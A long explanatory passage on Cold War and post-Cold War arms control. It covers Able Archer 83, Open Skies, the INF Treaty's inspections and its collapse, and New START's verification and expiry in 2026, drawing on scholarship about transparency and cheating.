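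The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 put into practice the idea Eisenhower had proposed in 1955. Its members, who eventually numbered 34, could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's whole territory at short notice, with cameras good enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Any member could buy copies of the pictures, which mattered most to countries without spy satellites. Flights began in 2002. The United States left in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and Russia left in December 2021.

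### Able Archer 83

The best-known exercise that may have looked like an attack, NATO's Able Archer 83, took place from 7 to 11 November 1983, before most of these rules existed. NATO headquarters in Western Europe practised requesting permission to use nuclear weapons and passing on the orders, in a scenario where NATO was losing a conventional war and escalated. Able Archer was an annual command post exercise, in which staff officers send messages and few troops move, but in 1983 it used a new message format and the staffs simulated every stage of alert.

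The exercise came at a bad time, ten weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down the Korean airliner and shortly before the first new American missiles arrived in West Germany. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been under orders to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government offices. During the exercise the Soviet air force stopped most routine flights and put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. American intelligence later reported that some of these aircraft had nuclear bombs on board. Leonard Perroots, the senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness in response.

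Experts have disagreed ever since about how dangerous this was. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not believed war was imminent. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board, which had seen more evidence, thought the United States might have placed relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger". The researcher Nate Jones, who collected the documents for a 2016 book, also believes the danger was real. The historian Simon Miles, drawing on Warsaw Pact archives in a 2020 article, argues that there was no war scare. He says the Soviet side had watched the exercise in earlier years and knew what it was, and that its system for detecting a surprise attack was hardly working yet.

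There is good evidence of a Soviet alert but little evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack. A government might sensibly go on alert even if it thinks an exercise is probably only an exercise. The alert would have become much more dangerous if the Americans had responded with their own, which the Soviets might have taken as confirmation that an attack was coming. Perroots made his decision without knowing how worried Soviet leaders were.

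Most of the measures described above would have done little during Able Archer. The hotline already existed, but nobody in Washington knew there was anything to explain. The exercise involved too few troops to meet even the Vienna Document's thresholds, and nobody launched a missile, so launch notifications would not have applied. A 1989 agreement requires two weeks' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year, but it would not have covered Able Archer, which practised using nuclear weapons in Europe. Observers at NATO headquarters could have seen that no real orders were going out, but they would also have learned how NATO releases nuclear weapons, an especially severe case of the trade-off between transparency and security.

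Notice of the date would not have helped much either, because the Soviets already knew it. They feared that an exercise might hide an attack, and an attacker would announce an exercise too. A routine channel between officers, like the later risk reduction centres, seems most likely to have helped. NATO could have used it to explain what was new that year, and the Americans could have asked why Soviet aircraft were on alert.

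### Russia's build-up around Ukraine

By 2021 all these measures were formally in place in Europe, but Russia had long been avoiding the ones that covered its army. It held so many snap exercises that unannounced concentrations of Russian troops had become normal. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for a joint exercise, 300 below the threshold for observers, while Western governments believed the real number was several times higher.

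Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia for an explanation in April 2021, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, and again in February 2022. Russia stayed away from the meetings that followed. In January 2022 it turned down a Latvian request to inspect areas near its western border, citing COVID-19. In February Russia sent troops to Belarus for another exercise. NATO estimated their number at 30,000, while Russia said the numbers taking part were within the Vienna Document's thresholds. Some of these troops later advanced on Kyiv.

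Russia hid very little by avoiding the rules. Commercial satellites photographed the camps, and American officials had been warning of an invasion since the autumn. On 18 February 2022 the American ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which oversees the Vienna Document, estimated the force in and around Ukraine at 169,000 to 190,000 personnel. Russia invaded six days later.

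The French and German governments, among others, had seen much the same forces and still doubted that Russia would invade. Their doubts were reasonable given troop numbers alone, because a government that wants concessions will mass the same army as one that wants a war. American officials were right largely because they also had secret intelligence about Russian plans, which observer visits would not have supplied.

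Notifications and observers are meant to prevent wars that start through misunderstanding, when a government fears a surprise attack, as Schelling worried. They don't address wars that a government starts because it expects to gain. Ukraine was not about to attack Russia, and more thorough proof of that would not have changed what President Putin wanted.

A war by decision can also rest on a mistake. Russia apparently expected Ukraine to collapse within days. This was the mistaken optimism that Fearon described, and better information might in principle have corrected it. But the Vienna Document provides for counting soldiers and tanks, whereas Russia mainly misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight and how poorly its own army would perform.

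The information still gave Western governments time to prepare sanctions and send weapons, and Ukraine moved aircraft and air defences before the first strikes. The build-up was fairly predictable, at least to those who believed the warnings, but this predictability did not lead to restraint.

### When openness helps

*Promoting Peace with Information* (2006), by the political scientist Dan Lindley, examines when information promotes peace, using European diplomacy after 1814 and four United Nations peacekeeping missions. Information helped most where people had little of it. Before Cambodia's first elections under the UN, some voters believed that the pencils in polling booths would transmit their votes to satellites. UN radio denied this and other rumours, and turnout reached 90 percent.

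Openness helped less where the two sides already knew a lot about each other, as Syria and Israel did on the Golan Heights, or where they were too suspicious to believe what they heard. In Cyprus, Greek and Turkish Cypriots quarrelled over whether the other side was repairing a fortification, which was allowed, or strengthening it, which was not. Peacekeepers' reports often failed to reassure them. Lindley concludes that openness works best in a "Goldilocks zone", where there is some misperception to correct but not so much that nobody will listen.

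His cases include no nuclear crisis, so they may not apply to the superpowers, but they fit the events of 2022 well. Satellites had already shown most of what observers could have seen, and the remaining doubts were about intentions.

Lindley also found that information can promote peace by making threats clearer. In January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret alliance against Russia and Prussia, which were threatening war over Poland and Saxony. The British foreign minister told the tsar about it the next day. Nobody felt reassured, and the crisis worsened at first, but Russia then made Prussia back down. Kosygin's message in 1967 may have worked similarly, although Israel's victory makes it hard to tell.

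Lord (2006), in *The Perils and Promise of Global Transparency*, is more pessimistic. She rejects the idea that openness inevitably leads to peace, and argues that the technologies that weaken government secrecy can also spread hatred and lies. One of her cases is the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Her argument also applies to rivals who are hostile and judge each other correctly. If a government fears that its neighbour wants war and then sees the neighbour's preparations clearly, it will be more afraid and may decide to strike first. Lindley found only rare cases in which information confirmed people's fears. Information did confirm Ukraine's fears in 2022, but those fears were correct, and keeping Ukraine ignorant would only have helped Russia.

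Defenders of these measures can fairly reply that negotiators never expected them to stop a government that had decided on war. Winkler made this point about the naval agreement three months after the invasion of Ukraine, writing that its negotiators wanted to prevent a misstep "that could be mistaken for an act of war". Judged by that aim, the measures have a much better record. Early in the war, American commanders in Europe and the Russian defence ministry set up a line to keep their forces from clashing by accident, and the launch notices continued.

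This standard is hard to apply because nobody can count the accidental wars that were avoided. The naval record offers the best evidence, because both navies logged their encounters before and after 1972 and their behaviour changed even when relations were bad. It also shows that such agreements still leave some things to luck and judgement. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone went down. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. Neither government escalated, and it helped that the drone had no crew.

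## The INF Treaty, limits with intrusive inspection

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned an entire class of missiles and sent inspectors into missile bases to check compliance. This went much further than the agreement European governments had reached in Stockholm fifteen months earlier, which let them observe one another's military exercises. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no earlier American treaty had put American inspectors on Soviet soil or Soviet inspectors on American soil. The inspections ended in 2001 but the ban continued until 2019, so researchers can study the treaty both with and without inspections.

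### Ten minutes' warning

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, but one fired across Europe can arrive in about ten minutes. Suppose a country needs three minutes to detect a launch and five more to confirm it and reach its leaders. Its leaders have 22 minutes to respond to the intercontinental missile and two to respond to the European one. With only two minutes, a government may decide to fire at the first alarm, which makes war by miscalculation more likely.

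The Soviet Union had long been able to hit Western Europe with its SS-4 and SS-5 missiles. According to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), Europeans worried about these less than they might have because the missiles were inaccurate, carried one warhead each and took so long to fuel that American reconnaissance might notice. In the mid-1970s Moscow began replacing them with the SS-20, which had three warheads, used solid fuel and travelled on a large lorry. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter about the American negotiator Paul Nitze, notes that SS-20s could hit every European capital and that the West had deployed nothing equivalent. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, there was no compelling reason for the SS-20, since Soviet forces had already caught up with American ones, though the older missiles were plainly out of date.

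In December 1979 NATO decided to offer the Soviet Union talks while preparing to put 572 American missiles in five European countries. Most were slow, low-flying cruise missiles, but 108 were Pershing II ballistic missiles for West Germany. Coe and Vaynman write that the Pershing II could strike Soviet leaders in Moscow with very little warning. American officials said its range of 1,800 kilometres fell short of Moscow, but a cautious Soviet planner could not count on that.

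### Why a ban was easier to check than a cap

When talks opened in November 1981, Reagan proposed that neither side should have any intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had hundreds and the United States had none in place, so many people thought he expected Moscow to refuse. Most other proposals would have capped the missiles rather than banned them. In 1982 Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a limit of 75 launchers each in Europe, but neither government accepted it. The Soviets walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived, and came back in 1985. As late as October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev were discussing a cap of 100 warheads each, all outside Europe. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give up the Soviet Union's remaining 100.

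A cap would have been hard to check. Suppose a treaty allows 100 missiles and the Soviet Union keeps 130. An analyst who sees one on a satellite photograph can't tell whether it is a violation, because it may be one of the permitted 100. To prove a violation, she would have to see more than 100 at about the same time. Under a ban, a photograph of a single missile would be enough to prove one. If the Soviet Union hid 30 missiles and she had a 2 percent chance of spotting each one in a given month, she would have a 45 percent chance of spotting at least one that month. A ban also ends test flights and crew training, so either would be evidence of cheating.

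A ban makes cheating easier to recognize, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it may also make cheating more rewarding. Under the INF Treaty the reward was small, because each superpower kept around ten thousand long-range warheads and a few hidden SS-20s would have added little. Bohlen and colleagues call the long-range warheads "strategic insurance" and think they gave both governments more freedom to act.

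The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and gave the two countries three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Missiles on ships and aircraft were exempt, and both countries could remove and keep the nuclear warheads. By the deadline they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Treaty Archive puts the Soviet share at 1,846, which leaves 846 for the United States.

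| Missiles destroyed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Range of 1,000 to 5,500 km | 677 | 889 |
| Range of 500 to 1,000 km | 169 | 957 |
| Total | 846 | 1,846 |

Moscow's restraint was real. It destroyed 654 SS-20s, which were modern and expensive, whereas it was glad to lose many of the tactical weapons it gave up in 1991. It also destroyed the SS-23, a newer missile that its army insisted could not fly as far as 500 kilometres. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton call the agreement "hugely unequal" and describe it as all that Moscow could salvage from its 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons.

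### From the data exchange to the factory gate

Verification began with each government telling the other how many missiles and launchers it had and where they were, and supplying diagrams of the sites. Both updated the figures every six months. In July and August 1988, teams of up to ten inspectors visited about 130 Soviet sites and 30 American ones to check this information. These baseline inspections gave each side a starting total from which to subtract the missiles it later saw destroyed.

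Inspectors then watched crews burn, crush, blow up or saw apart the missiles. The Soviet Union disposed of 72 SS-20s by launching them. When a base had no banned missiles left, inspectors could come within 60 days to confirm that it had closed.

Either side might secretly return missiles to a base, so each could also inspect the other's current and former sites at short notice. Each could make 20 of these visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. A team gave 16 hours' notice of its arrival and did not name the site until it had landed. The host then had one hour to stop any banned missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. Inspectors could look inside anything large enough to hold a banned missile.

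Inspectors could visit only sites on the lists, so satellites had to cover the rest of the country. To help satellite monitoring, Moscow agreed to open the garage roofs at bases for the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile, up to six times a year when Washington asked. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria disclosed that they had SS-23s that the lists did not cover. Moscow had given them the missiles without telling Washington, and inspectors had not found them. The missiles came to light only because communist governments had fallen.

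The most unusual inspections took place at two factories. The plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25. Up to 30 Americans lived beside it and watched its gate day and night. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

The Americans at Votkinsk had to check that the plant was not shipping SS-20s disguised as SS-25s. The two missiles had the same first stage and travelled in sealed canisters, so they looked much alike from outside. Opening every canister would have distinguished them but also shown the Americans how the SS-25 was built. Coe and Vaynman describe the solution, an X-ray scanner called CargoScan. The second stages had different dimensions, so the inspectors needed to measure only that part. If the measurements fitted an SS-25, the missile could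 leave. The scanner showed them almost nothing else, although the treaty also let them choose eight canisters a year to open.

In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the scanner raised the chance of detecting a violation while doing little to help the United States in a war. But Soviet officials needed to be convinced of this, and they continued to worry about the technology after American experts explained it to them during the talks. They complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed, and in early 1990 the plant sent out some missiles without letting the Americans scan them.

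Nobody expected the system to catch everything. The Soviet Union might have assembled SS-20s at another plant and hidden them in the forest. But a useful force would also have needed trained crews, maintenance and test flights, and the more of these it had, the more satellites and spies could find. Verification therefore probably met the Cambridge scholars' standard of adequacy, even though inspectors had no right to look everywhere.

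### How Washington rejected its own proposal

American negotiators had first asked for much more, calling for inspections of almost any missile-related site, "anytime, anywhere". They did so because satellites could count silos, but INF missiles were carried on launchers that could move at night. As long as the Soviet Union refused, American officials had little reason to ask what Soviet inspectors might learn in the United States.

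Moscow then began to agree, and in April 1987 Gorbachev proposed highly intrusive inspections to George Shultz, the American secretary of state. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation, said that inspectors should go inside missile factories, although by then the Americans wanted them only at the gates. Coe and Vaynman suspect that some of these offers were bluffs, but internal Soviet papers show that officials were seriously considering inspections.

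American officials now had to imagine Soviet inspectors near their stealth aircraft, advanced radars and weapons factories. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections at all. Officials called the original demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the Kellogg's factory that made the cereal. William Burns, director of the American disarmament agency, told Congress in 1988 that such inspections would put national security at unnecessary risk. The chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, wrote in his memoirs that getting closer to complete certainty about Soviet behaviour meant exposing more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

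By then the United States could drop "anytime, anywhere" inspections because it had an alternative. In late 1983 the Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of nuclear weapons, for ways to monitor a factory's exits. Sandia began work on specific designs in 1986 and built a full-scale demonstration site.

### Why Moscow changed its mind

Soviet officials had long said that American inspectors would look for weaknesses in Soviet weapons. By the second round of talks, several Soviet agencies had concluded that these fears were exaggerated. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about inspecting conventional forces, the diplomat Oleg Grinevsky argued that Soviet inspectors would learn useful things about American forces too. Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that the Americans would find Soviet divisions in Europe weak and disorganized and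 "see all that shame". The politicians overruled him and sent him to negotiate inspections.

Foreign Minister Shevardnadze later wrote that opposition to inspection was mainly "an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". By his account, inspections threatened the generals' reputations more than the country's security. Inspections may even have suited Gorbachev, who wanted more control over the armed forces and the arms industry. Much of this evidence comes from people who won the argument and had reason to make their opponents look foolish. Akhromeyev's worry also had some basis, since an enemy could exploit disorganized divisions in a war.

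### Less danger or more doubt

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty became possible because both governments came to see inspection as less dangerous. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) also argues that domestic political volatility, such as a change of leader or a wave of unrest, can make arms control more likely because it makes a government's rivals less sure of how it will behave.

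Doubt about a rival can make a government more willing to sign a treaty, depending largely on what it believed before. A government that is almost sure its rival will cheat has no reason to sign anything. If the rival then gets a new leader who might be different, a treaty becomes worth trying, provided it includes strong inspections. Vaynman calls this "risking". A government that trusts its rival may have relied on an informal understanding, and doubt will lead it to write the understanding down and add some light reporting. She calls this "hedging".

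Inspection is most useful when a state is unsure whether its rival will comply, as an invented example shows. Suppose a treaty is worth 5 to the state if the rival complies, −1 if the rival cheats and is caught, and −10 if the rival cheats undetected. Having no treaty is worth 0. Inspections reduce the treaty's value by 1 and catch 90 percent of cheating. Without them, the state catches none.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Treaty without inspections | Treaty with inspections |
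|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 50 percent | −2.5 | 0.55 |
| 90 percent | −8.5 | −2.2 |

In this example, an inspected treaty is the state's best choice only when the rival is about equally likely to cheat or comply. If the state expects cheating, it should stay out of the treaty, and if it expects compliance, the drawbacks of inspections slightly outweigh their benefits. The example leaves out the possibility that inspections will deter the rival from cheating, which would make them more attractive.

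To test the theory, Vaynman collected about 225 arms control agreements, the earliest from 1713. They include treaties between equals, demilitarized zones and terms that victors imposed on the defeated. The statistical part of the book compares pairs of states, including pairs that signed nothing. She measures volatility by changes of leaders and cabinets and by riots, strikes and demonstrations, using an existing database of political events in many countries. She uses logit models, which estimate how several factors affect the probability of an outcome, to test whether volatility makes agreement more likely, and related models to test whether it affects how much monitoring an agreement includes. She then examines the INF Treaty at length, along with agreements between Egypt and Israel in 1979, India and Pakistan in 1999, and Iran and six other powers in 2015.

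In her doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, Vaynman (2014) used data from 1816 to 2007. She found that changes of leadership and public unrest each made agreements more likely, and that their effect on monitoring depended on how the two states had previously regarded each other. These results cannot show that volatility was the cause in any particular case, so she also did archival research.

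Archival records show that officials had many doubts. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room to settle the remaining issues in the draft treaty. Verification was at the top of the list, and they argued over whether the new leaders in Moscow really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's troubles meant for arms control. A Soviet memorandum of December 1986 described him as being in a "serious position" at home after his party's losses in the congressional elections and the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran.

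The timing is harder for the theory to explain. Brezhnev died in November 1982, Andropov in February 1984 and Chernenko in March 1985, but only the last succession, which brought Gorbachev to power, led to a treaty. Vaynman discusses how Gorbachev's arrival differed from the earlier ones. But if only some new leaders make agreement possible, a leader's aims may matter more than the doubt he creates. Bohlen and colleagues, some of whom worked on the talks, emphasize that Gorbachev thought the Soviet economy could not support so much military spending. He also faced American missiles in Europe that had not been there in 1982, and he could get them removed only by giving up his own.

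The explanations are mostly compatible. Gorbachev's economic problems and NATO's missiles gave Moscow a reason to want a treaty. American doubts about him help explain why Washington insisted on inspections instead of taking his word. Factory-gate monitoring made inspections possible on terms Washington could accept. Coe and Vaynman's best evidence is that the two governments were still arguing about inspections in November 1987, after they had settled which missiles to ban. This shows that the trade-off could delay a treaty, but not that it was the main obstacle in 1983, when the two sides also disagreed widely about the limits themselves.

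### A violation after the inspectors left

The ban had no expiry date, but the inspections ended on 31 May 2001, after thirteen years. Few people objected, since the missiles were gone and relations were good. But Russia was becoming less happy with the ban, because China and other countries nearer to Russia than to the United States were free to build the missiles Russia had given up. According to Bohlen and colleagues, senior Russian officials suggested between 2005 and 2007 that Russia might leave the treaty unless other countries joined it.

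Russia stayed in the treaty but, according to American officials, began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in about 2008. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. American officials said that Russia had fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. The Obama administration raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Kieninger dates the missile's deployment to 2017.

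Russia denied breaking the treaty and said the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister and launcher to journalists and foreign officers near Moscow. American and other NATO officials stayed away, because the outside of a canister does not show how far the missile inside can fly. Russia also accused the United States of violations, arguing that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Washington kept its data on the Russian tests secret to protect its sources, so outsiders could not judge the evidence. The NATO allies, however, saw enough to endorse the American accusation in December 2018.

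Continuing the inspections might not have helped much. Short-notice teams could visit only listed sites, and the 9M729 came from a design bureau in Yekaterinburg, not from Votkinsk. American intelligence noticed the problem without inspectors, years before Russia deployed the missile, so by that measure unilateral monitoring was adequate.

Washington had more trouble deciding how to respond. The Obama administration tried persuasion. In 2017 the Trump administration imposed trade restrictions on two Russian companies and began research on a missile of its own. These measures fell far short of outweighing what Russia apparently expected to gain, so detection alone could not deter it. In 1983, by contrast, NATO had responded to the SS-20 by deploying missiles that Moscow badly wanted removed. After 2014 the United States had no comparable missile ready, and its allies were not eager to host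 one.

In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, although Shultz and Gorbachev had both called for the treaty to survive. It left on 2 August, and the treaty lapsed. Withdrawal was a poor way to punish Russia, because it lifted a limit that Washington said Russia was already breaking. It made more sense as a response to China, which had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

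Both countries have since fielded missiles that the treaty would have banned. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Dnipro in Ukraine. Russia ended its self-declared moratorium on deploying such missiles in August 2025, and Belarus announced in December that Oreshniks had gone on duty there. Russia fired another at western Ukraine in January 2026. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has also used the 9M729 against Ukraine. The US Army sent a Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, to the Philippines for an exercise in April 2024 and kept it there. That July the Biden administration announced a plan to send similar missiles to Germany from 2026. The American missiles carry conventional warheads, but the Oreshnik can carry nuclear or conventional ones, and a radar crew with ten minutes' warning could not tell which kind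 was coming.

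## New START, where inspections ended before the limits did

New START's inspections stopped in 2020, Russia stopped sharing data in 2023, and the limits expired in February 2026. The INF Treaty's ban had also outlasted its inspections, by eighteen years, but finding a single banned missile at any time would have proved a violation. New START capped weapons that both countries could lawfully keep, so compliance was harder to check with satellites alone.

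### What New START took from START I

New START took its method from the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, which George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, two months before they exchanged promises about tactical weapons. START I limited each country to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Each government declared what it had and where, reported changes as they happened, and let the other's inspectors check. To simplify counting, the treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. If the number was ten, every missile of that type counted as ten warheads, even if it carried six.

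START I's inspections ended when the treaty expired on 5 December 2009. A short 2002 treaty still capped deployed warheads at 2,200, but it included no new verification, according to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026). The paper quotes General Chilton, who warned Congress in 2010 that the lack of a new treaty would create "the worst of both possible worlds", because Russia would be under no constraints and Washington would have no insight into what it was doing.

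Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. The table gives its limits and the figures from the last full data exchange, in September 2022.

| | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 659 | 540 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | 800 | 759 |

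Russia was 160 below the limit on deployed missiles and bombers, so that limit probably did little to restrain it. The warhead limit may have restrained it more, since Russia was only one warhead below it. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so the totals understated how many warheads both countries could use.

The two governments had several ways of keeping each other informed. Michael Albertson, who took part in the talks, explains in a podcast interview, *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold?* (Albertson, 2026), that twice a year each side sent the other a declaration of everything it had, "in a big spreadsheet". Between declarations, they notified each other of changes through their nuclear risk reduction centres. Each country could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. A Bilateral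 Consultative Commission met twice a year to hear complaints and make small changes to the procedures. As in 1972, both sides promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means.

START I allowed more inspections than New START. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ready to START Inspections* reported in 2011 that the United States needed fewer because its inspectors already knew the Russian systems and because New START combined several older kinds of inspection into one.

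### Counting the warheads on one missile

New START counted the warheads each missile actually carried. This was fairer than START I's method but harder to check, because two identical missiles might carry different numbers. A satellite can photograph a silo or a submarine in port, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

To inspect a missile base, a team gave notice that it was coming but named the base only after landing. The host then had to stop moving missiles there. At the base, officers told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host's crew exposed its front section, with each warhead under a separate cover that hid its design but let the inspectors count it. If the host said that a covered object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector. The inspectors then compared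 their count with the number the officers had given for that missile.

Negotiators settled even small details in advance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?*, which draws on interviews with four specialists, notes that inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". The covers let inspectors learn one number and very little else, which handled the trade-off between transparency and security in much the same way as the scanner at Votkinsk.

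Checking one missile at a time can still deter large-scale cheating. Suppose a country has 300 missiles and secretly puts two extra warheads on 15 of them, a gain of 30. Inspectors who check ten randomly chosen missiles a year have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the 15. If the country overloads 60 missiles instead, it gains 120 warheads, but the chance of detection rises to about 90 percent. Inspectors might miss a small violation for a year or more but would probably find a large one quickly. This is close to what the Cambridge scholars meant by adequate verification.

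The inspectors also depended on the declarations. Finding six warheads on a missile would be evidence of cheating only if the host had declared fewer. Without declarations, inspectors would have had to count the warheads on every missile to tell whether a country was over the limit.

### Losing inspections, then data

In 2020 the two countries agreed to stop inspections because of COVID-19, but they continued to exchange data and notifications. The State Department still certified that Russia complied with the treaty in 2020 and 2021. In February 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it permitted.

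In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume. The State Department then reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022, although it thought Russia had not gone far above the limit and was probably below it at the end of the year. The lack of inspections could make the department less certain even if Russia's forces had not changed. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so even a small doubt about that figure left open the possibility of a violation.

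In February 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. According to *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, he said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base two months earlier, so he had some reason to fear what inspectors might learn. He also said that Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if Britain and France joined arms control talks.

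Russia stopped sending data and notifications under the treaty, as well as information from missile flight tests, and the United States took similar steps in return. Launch notices continued under the 1988 agreement, and Russia promised to keep to New START's limits.

The State Department now had to rely on national technical means. It continued to find no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. In January 2025, however, it said that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that American officials reached this conclusion without on-site inspections.

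A small excess could have had an ordinary cause. Suppose a submarine carrying 16 missiles with four warheads each enters service a month before an older one retires. A country that had 1,549 warheads would have 1,613 for that month. That would still break the limit, but Washington would have known from notifications what was happening, and the commission could have discussed it. Without notifications, analysts could not be sure whether Russia had broken the limit.

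An excess of 64 warheads is about 4 percent of the total and would hardly have changed the military balance. So for three years, American intelligence could still rule out the violations that mattered most, but it could not certify that Russia was below the limit of 1,550.

### Since the treaty expired

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe the central limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. He did not offer to bring back inspections or data exchanges. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, he also wanted the United States to avoid upsetting the balance in other ways, especially by building up its missile defences. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered it.

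The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump wrote that day that it was a bad deal for the United States and was being "grossly" violated, and he called for a modernized replacement. The Russian foreign ministry had just said that Russia was no longer bound by the limits. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament a week later that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

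The United States made no such promise. DiNanno told the disarmament conference in Geneva that it had warheads in reserve that it could deploy "if directed by the president". Congress had already set aside $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes, with work to begin no earlier than March 2026. The United States had closed four tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines to meet New START's limits. If its other forces have not changed since 2022, reopening all 56 would raise its total from 800 launchers and bombers to 856, above the limit it must observe for Lavrov's promise to hold.

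Both countries can also add warheads to their existing missiles, which specialists call uploading. The Federation of American Scientists made these estimates of the possible increases in February 2026.

| Where the extra weapons would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 in practice, 800–900 at most | 200–300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

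The United States could load bombs and cruise missiles at its bomber bases within days or weeks. Adding warheads to its submarines' missiles would take many months because each submarine has to return to port, and adding them to land-based missiles would take workers and money that the Air Force is already short of. If both countries loaded all the weapons they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double, though the Federation thinks this very unlikely. No treaty now requires either government to declare its totals, so the public depends on such estimates and on what officials choose to reveal.

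Talks have produced little. In February American and Russian officials reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi, but Putin's spokesman said any extension would have to be formal. Later that month the two sides met in Geneva to discuss a treaty that would include other nuclear powers. In July Russia's ambassador in Geneva told the state news agency Sputnik (2026) that New START had lapsed because Washington wanted to be able to use its reserve warheads.

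On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and agreed to hold "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limits. That morning Trump told Fox News that he had asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, and they had asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which may or may not mean that the position has changed. According to RIA Novosti (2026), Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters the next day that the meeting might be a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, with or without China.

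### Albertson's treaty without ceilings

In March 2026, Albertson proposed that the next treaty restore the information New START provided, but he does not think it needs New START's ceilings. He writes in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* that the treaty's main purpose would be to avoid "wasteful or costly bilateral misperceptions" (Albertson 2026). Albertson is deputy director of a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory but writes in a personal capacity.

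Under Albertson's plan, the United States and Russia would exchange data on all their nuclear weapons, including the tactical weapons and new long-range Russian systems that New START did not cover. Inspectors would visit warhead storage sites to confirm the data. The treaty would last five years, with an option to extend it for five more. Either country could withdraw, the United States if China's forces grew and Russia if American missile defences expanded. Albertson says firm limits on the two countries' forces are "either wholly unnecessary" or could safely be set higher than before.

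He expects limits to be the hardest part to negotiate, and he wants the United States to be free to respond to China. He still wants a binding treaty, because in his experience governments usually cannot share classified data without one. To illustrate the value of information, he says American officials know Russia's forces well after decades of data and dialogue but have competing theories about what China has and where it is heading.

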